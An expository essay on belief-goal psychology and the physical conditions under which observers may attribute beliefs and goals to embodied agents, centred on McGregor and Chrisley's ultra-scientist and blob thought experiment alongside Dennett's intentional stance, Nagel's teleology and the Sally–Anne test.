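# Belief-Goal Psychology and the Physical Conditions for Representation in Embodied Agents

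## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

Belief-goal psychology is the practice of explaining and predicting what a system does by what it aims at and how it takes the world to be. People routinely apply it to one another and to their pets, and more hesitantly to chess programs and robots. All of these are physical things, and a physicist could in principle describe their movements without mentioning goals or beliefs. This raises the question of which physical facts make a belief-goal explanation right for some systems when it would add nothing for others. The question arises most directly for embodied agents, which are systems with a physical boundary that affect their surroundings through actuators (muscles, wheels, a gripper) and are affected by them through sensors.

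In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. If she had wanted a beer but thought there was none in the fridge, she might have walked to the shop instead. The explanation still holds if the fridge turns out to have been empty, because she acted on what she believed.

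Philosophers call the everyday theory that explains behaviour by beliefs and goals folk psychology. It is a theory only in a loose sense, because the people who use it rarely state it. *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) describes it as implicit and fallible, though good enough to support ordinary social life. It also covers moods, habits and free will, but people rely mainly on beliefs and goals to predict what somebody will do next.

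### Two rules of prediction

The fridge explanation follows a general rule, which McGregor and Chrisley set beside a simpler one that leaves beliefs out:

- The belief-goal rule: expect an agent to do what would bring about its goals if its beliefs were true.
- The goal-only rule: expect an agent to do what will bring about its goals in the actual world.

The two rules give different predictions only when an agent is wrong about something that matters to the task. An observer could watch well-informed agents for years without finding a reason to prefer the longer rule.

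Developmental psychologists commonly use the Sally–Anne test to study whether children understand false beliefs. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, took the method from a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. To find out whether autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs to other people, they compared them with children with Down's syndrome and with typically developing children.

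Someone who uses the goal-only rule reasons that Sally wants the marble in her hand and the marble is in the box, so she will go to the box. Someone who uses the belief-goal rule asks what would get Sally the marble if the world were as she believes it to be, and predicts that she will go to the basket. According to Leslie (2000), a correct prediction must take into account both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about its location, which became false when Anne moved it. Sally may well find her marble eventually, but the experimenter asked about her next move, which the goal-only reasoner gets wrong.

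Young children tend to point to the box. According to Leslie (1994), numerous studies show that by about four they solve the problem by attributing a false belief to Sally. Claims about younger children are less certain. A well-known experiment tracked where two-year-olds look in anticipation of an agent's action, but *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) failed to reproduce its result and concluded that the method cannot assess false-belief understanding at that age. McGregor and Chrisley also mention a dispute over whether the younger children's difficulty lies in imagining a false belief or in the wording of the question. Neither doubt affects the logical point that Sally goes to a different container under each rule.

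Philosophers usually pair belief with desire rather than with goal. A desire can be a standing preference, such as for a quiet life, that is never completed. A goal is narrower. It is an outcome, such as having the marble in hand, that an observer explains a system's behaviour as tending to bring about. McGregor and Chrisley choose goals because specific, attainable outcomes keep their argument simple. A belief, in the philosophers' sense, is the attitude of taking something to be the case. It need not involve conviction or reflection, as most people believe that they have heads without thinking about it.

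### Content, vehicle and error

Beliefs can be false, and the terms for describing this are easiest to learn from a map. Suppose a walker's map of a valley shows a footbridge at a bend in the river. The paper and ink are the vehicle, the physical thing that represents. The valley is the target, the part of the world that the map is about. The content is how the map presents the valley, in this case as having a footbridge at the bend. The map is accurate if the valley is as the map presents it.

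If a flood carries off the bridge, the map still shows a bridge at the bend, so it is now wrong. This is misrepresentation, in which a representation keeps its content but is inaccurate. If the content changed to fit whatever the valley was like, no map could mislead anyone. The survey *The Many Problems of Representation* makes the same point about thoughts, arguing that illusion and deception are possible because target and content are distinct and can fail to match. It adds that a representation always has content but may lack a target. A map of an invented island, for example, shows mountains and harbours, but there is no island to check it against.

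Different vehicles can carry the same content, and so can different attitudes. A paper map and a phone screen can both show a bridge at the bend, and a walker can believe that there is a bridge there or want there to be one. If there is no bridge, the map and the belief are mistaken, but the desire is not. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief ought to match the world but a desire need not.

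The comparison between beliefs and maps has limits. Philosophers disagree about whether human beliefs are more like maps or more like sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the case for each. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast, much as revising one belief seems to change many others. But a sentence can leave open how many lakes lie east of the mountain, which a map cannot easily do, and people hold inconsistent beliefs that would be hard to draw on a single map.

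### Why aboutness looks hard to fit into physics

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", a term that has nothing special to do with intending. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that intentionality distinguishes the mental from the physical, and that no physical phenomenon could have it. Few now accept that conclusion in full, but the features that impressed him are real.

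Unlike a physical relation, a belief can concern something that does not exist. A chair cannot stand next to a table unless there is a table, but people have believed in Poseidon, and early chemists had beliefs about phlogiston, a substance they thought burning released. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) show in *Intentionality* that such beliefs are not about ideas in the believer's head. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond, for example, does not want the idea of one, since he already has that. Aboutness also depends on how a thing is described, while physical relations do not. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler whatever I may think. But I can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

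The other difficulty is error, which Dennett and Haugeland illustrate with an American drinks machine. The machine enters an internal state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter, but it also enters Q for certain slugs. The same physical laws govern both cases, and nothing in those laws marks one as a detection and the other as a mistake. Accepting the slug is a mistake because the designers and owners wanted the machine to detect quarters. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which for some years were physically so similar to American quarters that vending machines could not tell them apart. Its mechanism is unchanged, but entering Q for an American quarter is now a mistake.

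Drinks machines and maps get their content from the people who make and use them, which philosophers call derived intentionality. This explanation is hard to extend to minds. A photograph shows a party because viewers see the party in it, but nobody reads the neural activity in a brain, and if somebody did, that reader's thoughts would need explaining in turn. Several theories try to explain how a state could have content without a reader. According to the survey of the problems of representation, there is no wide agreement that any of them has succeeded, and if none can, we must either accept dualism, with aboutness as an inexplicable extra property of minds, or give up on explaining the mind by representations.

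### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) starts with the strategies an observer can use to predict a thing's behaviour. The search for content inside the head, by contrast, may start in the wrong place.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook makes a simple prediction of this kind when he expects a pot left on the burner to boil dry. Dennett assumes that this strategy always works in principle, though it is often unworkable in practice.

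An observer who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions cover only designed behaviour, so the observer has to go back to physics to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

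From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs. This is the belief-goal rule with instructions for working out the beliefs and goals. For beliefs, Dennett's first instruction is to attribute the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. Sally saw the marble go into the basket and was absent for the rest, so the instruction gives the right starting point for her as well, though a false belief always needs a further explanation of how it arose (here, that the marble moved while she was away).

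Predictions from the intentional stance are coarse. You may be able to predict which side a politician will take, but not the exact words of his speech. In chess, a typical position allows many legal moves, and the stance narrows them to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. That is a large gain for someone who knows nothing about the opponent's brain or circuitry.

### Realism, interpretationism and eliminativism

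Philosophers disagree about what the success of the intentional stance shows about an agent. Realists about representation hold that having beliefs and goals requires inner states that carry content and help cause behaviour. On this view, if a man believes that there is milk in the fridge, something in his brain represents the milk as being there and helps cause him to walk to the kitchen. The best-known version is Jerry Fodor's, in which the representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought". Mandelbaum and Ballarini use "realism" more broadly, applying it to anyone who thinks that talk of belief is legitimate, including people who deny that beliefs are inner representations.

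Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and goals consists in being well described as having them. On Dennett's version, a believer is a system about whose behaviour an observer can reliably make many predictions by taking the intentional stance. Dennett holds that observers can choose whether to take the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. If they do not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. On this view, two schemes of interpretation may work equally well, and then there may be no fact about which of them gives the person's true beliefs.

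Eliminativists think that there are no beliefs. They think folk psychology is a bad theory whose posits a mature neuroscience will drop, as chemistry dropped phlogiston. The suggestion is worth taking seriously because something similar has happened to other folk theories. But the record of proposed replacements counts against it so far. Dennett and Haugeland point out that behaviourist theories tend to bring back the notions they were meant to exclude, for instance by defining a stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus.

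Realists and interpretationists disagree about a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves just like a normal human being. An interpretationist can conclude from his behaviour alone that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A realist thinks that whether he believes this depends on what goes on inside him, and treats his behaviour as excellent evidence of that.

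### Two questions

The disagreement over Rudolfo mixes two questions that are better treated separately. The first, the attribution question, is when an observer is entitled to explain and predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The second, the content question, is what makes a state inside a system mean something, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate.

We can answer the attribution question without answering the content question. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and that you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. The advice is sound, but nobody concludes from it that a lightning bolt contains a state which means that the ground is over there. The electrician made an as-if attribution, which is a claim that something behaves as though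 it had certain beliefs and goals, whether or not it has them.

A state may also have content without being a belief. Psychologists say that a person's auditory system can represent a difference in timing between two sounds even when she is unaware of the difference. If they are right, a good theory of content should explain what gives that state its content. It would not follow that she has a belief about the timing, or that anyone could predict her behaviour better by crediting her with one.

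A committed interpretationist will object that the separation is artificial, at least for belief. Dennett holds that really believing something is just having that belief according to the most predictive interpretation of the system, so once the attribution is justified, there is nothing further to find out. He may be right, but this is a substantial claim about what belief is, which realists reject, and it needs a separate argument. Evidence that belief-goal explanations work for a system does not favour his view over realism, because both sides accept that evidence.

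McGregor and Chrisley argue that, for certain systems, an observer who has only the physical stance would still have good reason to arrive at something very like the belief-goal rule. They limit their argument to the attribution of beliefs and goals, and deliberately do not say what it implies about beliefs or goals in the system itself.

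## Goals: predicting a system from where it ends up

The goal-only rule explains what a system does now by an outcome that comes later, and anyone who tries to put the rule in physical terms has to deal with that. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought scientists had abandoned purpose mainly for this reason. Earlier writers had defined teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, so that it required a cause that came after its effect. Scientists rejected purpose along with the late cause, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues wanted to bring back purpose alone.

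### Purpose as feedback

According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction from Santa Fe Institute Press, the 1943 paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one.

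Rosenblueth and colleagues define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They deny that every machine is purposeful. A clock's designer had a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, uses negative feedback. Its remaining error relative to the target controls what it does next, and signals from the target restrain movements that would carry it past. Each signal reaches the torpedo before the correction it causes, so no cause has to work backwards in time.

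Signals from the goal need not continue throughout the movement. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to alter the movement, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" still counts the strike as purposeful. But the paper holds that some signal from the goal must reach the system at some point.

### Purpose as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by a pattern in their behaviour rather than by a particular mechanism. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Nagel's two marks of such a system. Its behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different paths or from different starting points. Its behaviour is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's example was the water content of a mammal's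 blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. Suppes's (1980) *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* stresses that this analysis uses no specifically biological notions, which is why Nagel could claim that goal explanations in biology have the same structure as explanations in physics.

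Even a marble in a bowl has both marks. When flicked in any direction, it rolls back to the bottom. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because they require purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy, and the marble's energy comes only from the flick. They seem right to exclude it, but not for this reason. If a battery-powered magnet helped to draw a steel marble back, the apparatus would be using its own energy, but it would seem no more purposeful than before.

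Nagel added a third requirement, that the variables controlling the process be independent. Within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. While the governor is detached from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The spread depends on the speed only because of how the parts fit together. The marble seems to fail the independence requirement, because gravity and the shape of the bowl determine how its variables are related.

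Bedau replies that if someone shatters the bowl, the marble stops returning, so its return also depends on how the parts fit together. He tries six ways of tightening Nagel's account, and finds that each either attributes a goal to some pendulum that plainly has none or excludes genuine cases such as the blood. He concludes that the account leaves out value. If a creature kept its balance by means of a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, the object's return would do the creature some good, and so would contribute to a goal.

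Bedau may be right about what people ordinarily mean by a goal, although he offers value only as a necessary condition. We would still need an account of what it is for something to have interests, and survival is an obvious candidate. But his example also shows that value makes no difference to prediction, since the marble rolls the same way inside the creature as it does on a table.

A homing missile that hits its target is an easy case of goal-directedness, since it can start from many places and turns when its target turns. But if its steering over-corrects, each swing is wider than the last and the missile flies past. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine like this and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They assume that the machine has a goal and misses it. If plasticity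 and persistence require a system to reach the outcome, however, a missile that always overshoots has no goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure.

The problem is worse when an animal looks for food that is not there. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. If the hole is empty, no mouse is sending the cat any signals, and the cat never reaches the outcome that would identify its goal. Its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is after a bird. One natural repair is to say that if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, and kept chasing it when it dodged. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making this precise either face counterexamples or become vacuous. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real disposition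 of the system that we cannot reduce to anything simpler.

We can predict what a cat will do without a full account of its goal. We can use a record of past outcomes, which a physicist can collect. Cats that wait at mouseholes have often caught mice and seldom birds, so we can base our predictions on the outcome of catching a mouse. This method doesn't explain what the goal of a single unsuccessful cat consists in, and it doesn't help with a goal that no such animal has ever reached.

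### The ultra-scientist and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley have an imaginary "ultra-scientist" collect it, a competent empirical scientist who cannot apply the vocabulary of agency or mind to anything she studies. She could neither pass nor fail the Sally–Anne test, because the question of where Sally will look for her marble would mean nothing to her. The question would have to be reworded to ask which container the Sally object is about to move closer to. She would answer that she does not know the object's internal mechanisms and has not observed it enough to say, and she would give the same answer if human actors replaced the dolls.

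A scientist like this may be impossible, since perhaps nobody could learn science, or even a language, without treating other people as agents. The paper accepts that it is taking liberties, but says its argument needs only her reasoning to be sound and not to depend on any psychological premise. It still describes the scientist herself as someone who reasons and expects things, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not explain all talk of minds in physical terms.

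The scientist studies a blob 1 cm across, of a kind she has never seen. A mechanism releases a ball-bearing at the top of a rugged slope, which channels it into one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, that open above a flat floor. A fine line divides the floor in half. Before each trial an automatic device puts the blob at the same spot on the floor, and the trial ends six seconds after the ball's release. The scientist learns which chute the ball fell through, when it fell, and the blob's maximum speed and final position, but she does not see the blob's path.

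After many trials she has three results:

- The ball never takes more than 5 seconds to fall through a chute.
- In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the ball's chute within 5 seconds.
- The blob never exceeds a certain top speed.

She then starts a new trial, and wants to know which side of the line the blob will be on after 3 seconds.

### From the end to the middle

The paper leaves the blob's top speed as an unknown. Suppose it is 2 cm/s, and that the line runs midway between the chutes, 5 cm from each. Assume for now that the blob will reach the ball's chute on time. If the ball is going to fall through the left chute, the blob will be under that chute at 5 seconds. It can move at most 4 cm between 3 and 5 seconds, so at 3 seconds it must already be within 4 cm of the chute, which puts it at least 1 cm to the left of the line. Even if we measure from the blob's centre and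 allow half a centimetre for its width, the whole blob is on the left.

The scientist has worked out where the blob is at 3 seconds without knowing how it moves or what makes it move. McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. She infers something about the middle from what she knows about the start, what she expects at the end, and some constraints on what can happen between them. They compare it to a boundary value problem in mathematics, in which one finds a curve's shape from its two ends and some conditions on how it may bend.

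The method has definite limits. With these figures it settles the blob's side only after 2.5 seconds, because before that the blob has time to come back from across the line. It may even set off in the wrong direction. If the top speed were 2.5 cm/s or more, the side at 3 seconds would be open as well. The arrival time also matters. A blob that only had to be under the chute when the trial ended, at 6 seconds, could be 6 cm away at 3 seconds, which is far enough to be on the wrong side. (The scientist's data include the blob's final position but not when it got there, so we have to take the 5-second arrival as given.)

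An observer who understood how the blob works could reason forwards instead. She would use a rule that gives the blob's position each second from its position a second earlier and the way the ball started. With this rule, she could calculate where the blob is after 1 second, then 2, then 3. This would normally give an exact position, whereas interpolation gives a region. But it requires detailed knowledge of what the blob does from moment to moment, which the ultra-scientist lacks.

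### How confident she can be

The geometric argument depends on the blob reaching the correct chute, which it does not always do, and the ball is not perfectly predictable either. In an appendix, McGregor and Chrisley divide the release settings into those that normally send the ball left and those that normally send it right. They assume that the two classes are equally common, that the ball takes the expected chute 99% of the time, that the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90% of the time, and that a blob which travels right cannot end up under the left chute. The question is then how likely the blob is to travel left when the mechanism uses a left setting.

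In a run of 1,000 trials, 500 would have left settings. In 5 of those 500 the ball falls right, and the blob may follow it. In 100 of the 1,000 trials the blob goes to the opposite chute from the ball. The assumptions don't determine how those 100 divide between left and right settings, so a cautious estimate puts them all in trials where the setting was left and the ball fell left. The blob then goes right in at most 105 of the 500 trials and left in at least 395 (79%).

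McGregor and Chrisley get 78% because they use 0.01 as the probability that the setting is left and the ball falls right. But 0.01 is the probability that the ball falls right given a left setting. Only half the settings are left, so the joint probability is 0.005. Their bound still holds, because a chance of at least 79% is also at least 78%.

The same argument gives 79% for right settings. The best guarantee over all trials is higher, at 89%, because the 100 trials in which the blob and the ball diverge can all have left settings or all have right settings, but not both. If they all have left settings, the results are as follows.

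| Release setting | Trials | Ball takes the unexpected chute | Blob goes to the other chute from the ball | Blob travels to the expected side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 5 | 100 | 395 (79%) |
| Right | 500 | 5 | 0 | 495 (99%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 890 (89%) |

The 100 failures are a fifth of the trials in one class but only a tenth of all trials. Dividing them differently would improve one row, worsen the other and leave the total at 890, unless the two kinds of failure occurred in the same trial. They would then cancel, because a blob that fails to follow a stray ball goes to the side the scientist expected.

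The appendix also gives a general rule. Let *b* be a later outcome and *a* an earlier step. Then:

P(*a*) ≥ [P(*b*) − P(*b* | not *a*)] / [1 − P(*b* | not *a*)]

If an outcome is 90% likely and cannot happen without a particular step, that step is at least 90% likely. If the outcome would happen half the time without the step, that minimum falls to 80%, and if it would happen 90% of the time without the step, the minimum is zero. For Nagel's account, this means that the more routes a system has to its goal, the less knowing the goal helps to predict any one step. Plasticity makes the outcome easier to predict but the steps toward it harder, and the ultra-scientist can predict those steps only because the blob is slow.

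### No causes from the future

Suppose the ball drops from the left chute at 4.5 seconds. At the start of the trial, the scientist used the release setting and the record of earlier trials to predict that drop, and used the predicted drop to work out where the blob would be at 3 seconds. She inferred an earlier event from a later one, but the later event did not cause the earlier one. Presumably the release affects both the ball's route and, through something the blob can detect, the blob's movement. If somebody caught the ball at 4 seconds, her prediction about the drop would be wrong, but the blob would still have been where it was at 3 seconds.

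Physicists reason this way about things that nobody thinks have purposes. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) reports Nagel's point that extremal principles let us state classical mechanics in teleological language. To use such a principle, a physicist fixes a particle's start and end points and finds the path between them for which a certain quantity is minimal, or at least stationary. This does not imply that the end point pulls the particle towards it.

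### When a goal description is worth having

The ultra-scientist could in principle describe the blob without mentioning where the ball ends up. The release setting reliably determines which chute the ball falls through, so she could list all the settings after which the blob goes left. But the slope is rugged, and a tiny change in the release can send the ball the other way, so her list would be long, with no visible pattern. The description "the blob ends up under the chute that the ball falls through" covers every case.

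The advantage depends on the slope. If every ball that started to the left came out on the left, she could say that the blob goes left when the ball starts left, without mentioning the end. McGregor and Chrisley conclude that a goal-like explanation is appropriate when the system tends, from some starting conditions, to bring about a certain later outcome, and when the most practical way to predict what it does in between is to use both the starting conditions and that outcome.

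The second condition makes the explanation depend partly on who is predicting. A scientist who took the blob apart and found a simple mechanism might no longer need its goal to predict what it does, although its behavior would be the same. In a passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel similarly suggests that how we classify a system may depend on our perspective and on what we already assume, recalling that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. But not everything depends on the observer, since the settings that send the ball left form a patternless list whether or not anyone tries to write it down.

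### The rock on the slope

McGregor and Chrisley give an example that seems to count against their own conditions. They use it to reply to another of Dennett's examples, in which one of his calculating Martians watches a human overhear one side of a telephone call and correctly predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. Dennett says the prediction would look like magic to the Martian, because the Martian lacks the intentional stance. McGregor and Chrisley answer that a Martian who could only calculate forwards would be just as amazed by somebody watching a rock roll down a rugged hill. The person sees nothing the rock could catch on, expects it to reach the bottom, and infers that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian gets the same answer by computing every bounce.

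Temporal interpolation therefore works on the rock, which appears to meet both conditions. The rock tends to end up at the bottom, and on a rugged slope the practical way to predict the middle of its path is from where it starts and ends. Requiring persistence would help a little, because a rock that lodges in a hollow stays there while a missile steers round an obstacle, but the marble in the bowl is persistent too.

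The rock would count heavily against the two conditions if they were a test for having goals in the everyday sense, but McGregor and Chrisley claim only that the conditions justify a very limited sort of teleological explanation. They say that a Martian who learned to interpolate the rock's path would not have acquired anything like psychological concepts by doing so. On this reading, the rock helps their case by showing that reasoning from ends is a normal part of physical reasoning, which the ultra-scientist needs no special justification to use. However, a successful prediction from an end point is then very weak evidence that a system has a goal in any richer sense.

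They also concede that, on the evidence so far, something like magnetism might simply be drawing the blob to the ball. The three results don't require the scientist to ask how the blob takes the world to be. That changes in a second version of the experiment, in which she closes the slope off from the blob and then uses a magnetic field to divert the ball.

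## Beliefs: predicting a system that is wrong about its surroundings

In the second version of the experiment, McGregor and Chrisley reveal equipment they had kept from the reader. The slope stands in a lead-lined box with an open front, which a remote mechanism shuts soon after the ball starts rolling. The box hangs from a few sturdy cables in a vacuum chamber. The scientist releases the ball with a setting that normally sends it through the left chute, waits for the box to close, and switches on a magnetic field inside it. The field diverts the ball, so it will now come out on the right. She again wants to know which side of the line the blob will be on after 3 seconds.

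Her record seems to suggest that the blob will end up on the right, because it nearly always ends up under the chute that the ball falls through. McGregor and Chrisley argue that she should instead expect it on the left.

### Why the blob should go the wrong way

Their argument assumes that causes act locally. The surroundings can affect the blob only through what happens at its surface, and they take this to hold even for gravity. The scientist can therefore draw a closed boundary around the blob and consider only its inner state when the field comes on and everything that reaches the boundary from then until the 3-second mark. Together these determine how the blob moves during that time or, if the blob is partly random, how likely each movement is.

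This is true by definition, since McGregor and Chrisley count every outside influence on the blob as part of what reaches its boundary. But the premise that the field changes neither the blob's inner state nor anything at the boundary could be false. The lead blocks most electromagnetic influences, the cables make vibrations unlikely, and little can diffuse through a vacuum, but the blob might still track the ball by its gravity or by some principle unknown to physics. The scientist's guess is reasonable, and McGregor and Chrisley stipulate that the blob's behaviour confirms it.

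They understand causal influence in terms of interventions. Running sprinklers tend to go with hot weather and wet pavements, but turning on a sprinkler on a dull day wets the pavement without changing the weather. Similarly, the scientist has to ask what would change at the blob's boundary if she switched on the field, not what usually goes along with a ball coming out on the right.

If nothing would change, the blob will move as it would have with the field off, and she already knows how to predict that. With the earlier figures (a top speed of 2 cm/s and a line 5 cm from each chute), a left setting gives at least a 79% probability that the blob is on the left at 3 seconds, with or without the field. A blob heading for the left chute is at least 6 cm from the right one at that point. It can't reach the right chute before 6 seconds, and the ball falls within 5, so the blob misses the ball,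 although the same movement would otherwise have put it underneath.

The argument requires the box to close in ordinary trials too, as McGregor and Chrisley seem to intend, because otherwise the closed front would itself be something new at the blob's boundary. It also requires the ball to still be in the box at 3 seconds. If the ball dropped from the right chute after 2 seconds, the blob might detect it and turn round.

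### Which part is the belief

McGregor and Chrisley generalise from this case. Suppose a system usually brings about a certain outcome in a typical environment, and for a while an atypical environment affects it in exactly the same way. They argue that during that time the system is likely to behave in ways consistent with the outcome occurring in the typical environment, even if this behaviour prevents the outcome in the actual one. We can get the belief-goal rule just by relabelling the parts, as the table does for the blob and for Sally.

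| Part of the explanation | Blob experiment | Sally–Anne test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The blob | Sally |
| Sensory input | Whatever reaches the blob's boundary | What Sally has seen |
| Goal | Being under the chute that the ball falls through | Having the marble in her hand |
| Event that does not reach the agent | The field diverts the ball | Anne moves the marble |
| Belief | The field is off | The marble is still in the basket |

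An ultra-scientist who had watched people fetch things from baskets could now answer the question about Sally, if it were suitably worded. Anne moved the marble without affecting Sally, so the Sally object should approach the container where the marble would be if Anne had left it alone.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, had already proposed a very similar rule for animals that look for food. He noticed that animals make mistakes, so they don't always do what will get them food. For each episode, he defines a "comparison set" of environments that resemble the actual one in ways that matter given the animal's senses, and in which the animal can do something to get food. Under his rule, the animal moves in a way that would probably get it food if its environment belonged to the set. McGregor and Chrisley replace this sensory resemblance with sameness of causal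 effect at a boundary, which a physicist can test.

They restate their argument as three conditions that together justify a belief-goal explanation. The first two, which are the conditions for a goal-like explanation, are that the system tends to bring about a later outcome and that using this outcome is the most practical way to predict the steps before it. The third is that an event can occur in between that cannot affect the system's behaviour until the time of the outcome, but will prevent the outcome if that behaviour stays the same.

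When such an event occurs, the observer should imagine a world without it and expect the system to do what would bring about the outcome in that world. McGregor and Chrisley claim only that the conditions are sufficient, and allow that simpler ones might be too.

The third condition is easy to meet. Suppose a rugged gully always channels falling rocks into a fence post at the bottom of a hill, and somebody pulls out the post while a rock is on its way. The rock arrives where the post used to be, as if it believed the post was still there and wanted to hit it. McGregor and Chrisley did not think their own rolling rock called for psychological concepts, but this rock meets their conditions as worded. They could accept this result, since the conditions concern only whether a system behaves "as if" it believed something, but then we learn very little about the rock by attributing an as-if belief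 to it.

### Whether the belief does any work

A sceptic might say that the word "belief" adds nothing to the prediction, because anything, even a table, will do the same thing if it is in the same inner state and receives the same input.

This is right about the causal step, which establishes only that the trial with the field will go like a trial without it. But the scientist has never recorded where the blob is at 3 seconds, so she also needs the goal to work out what it does when the field is off. The "belief" is her name for the circumstances she assumes when she works this out. It also saves her effort, because she could make the same prediction without new trials if an assistant diverted the ball by hand inside the closed box, or if a trapdoor did. McGregor and Chrisley describe the gain as the ability to predict an unusual outcome, in which the blob and the ball end up in different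 places, from statistics in which they usually meet.

Still, the blob's belief does much less than a person's. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge leads her to the fridge if she wants a beer, and might keep her out of the kitchen if she is trying to give up drinking. Because the same belief can combine with different goals, we can test our guesses about her beliefs and her goals separately. The scientist has seen the blob pursue only one goal, so she can't test her guesses this way. McGregor and Chrisley are right to use the terms "proto-intentionality" and belief-like states rather than beliefs.

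### What counts as typical

According to McGregor and Chrisley, the content of a system's belief is the most typical state of affairs compatible with what has reached its senses so far. They adapt this from Dennett, who held that a system has the beliefs it would have if it were ideally placed in its environmental niche. Their requirement is weaker, since a typical environment is just one in which some later event is easy to predict. The scientist therefore doesn't need to know what the blob is for or where it came from, but she still has to decide which trials to count when judging what is typical.

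Suppose the field is on in 900 of 1,000 trials. For simplicity, suppose also that the field always switches the ball to the other chute, and that the blob always goes where the ball would have gone without the field. The blob and the ball then end up apart in 900 trials and together in 100. An observer working from this record will conclude that the blob's goal is to be under the chute that the ball does not use. When the field is off and the blob meets the ball, she will say that the blob wrongly believed the field was on. The blob's insides and its response to each release are the same as before, but she now attributes the opposite goal and the opposite belief to it.

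This doesn't make her predictions of the blob any worse, but it's a serious problem if we want to know what the blob believes, because the answer depends on which trials we choose. If the field were on in exactly half of the trials, neither outcome would be typical, and the first condition would fail.

For Dennett, what counts as a mistake by his drinks machine depends on its owners' wishes, not on frequency. Nobody has such wishes about the blob. Bennett thinks the drinks machine's behaviour is too simple to support talk of error, so we don't need a verdict on it. For animals, he thinks the rest of their behaviour can provide evidence of error. He describes an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes takes in a piece of bark that the wind blows past. We could say it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is getting something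 small and dark. But if the animal also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have some reason to say it was after flies.

The scientist could try something similar by putting the ball on the open floor, in plain view of the blob. If the blob approached it, this would be evidence that the blob tends to seek the ball, however often the field had been on. But she would need behaviour from outside the original experiment, which McGregor and Chrisley's conditions do not require.

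### A clock in the wrong time zone

Suppose somebody in London sets an alarm clock for seven, and a courier flies it to New York the evening before. At home it rings at seven every morning, but in New York it rings at two. The flight has not affected its works, so the third condition applies, and the clock behaves as if it believed that it was still in London and wanted to ring at seven local time. (A phone would pick up the local time from the network, so the move would reach it and it would ring at seven.)

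Whether the clock meets the condition about practicality depends on who is predicting it. Its hands advance at a steady rate and the alarm goes off when they reach the set time, so someone who can see the dial doesn't need to reason back from the outcome, and the clock seems to fail the condition. But a neighbour who has only ever heard the alarm through the wall knows only that it rings at seven, and for him the outcome may be the most practical guide. The three conditions are also only sufficient, so a system that fails one of them might still have beliefs and goals.

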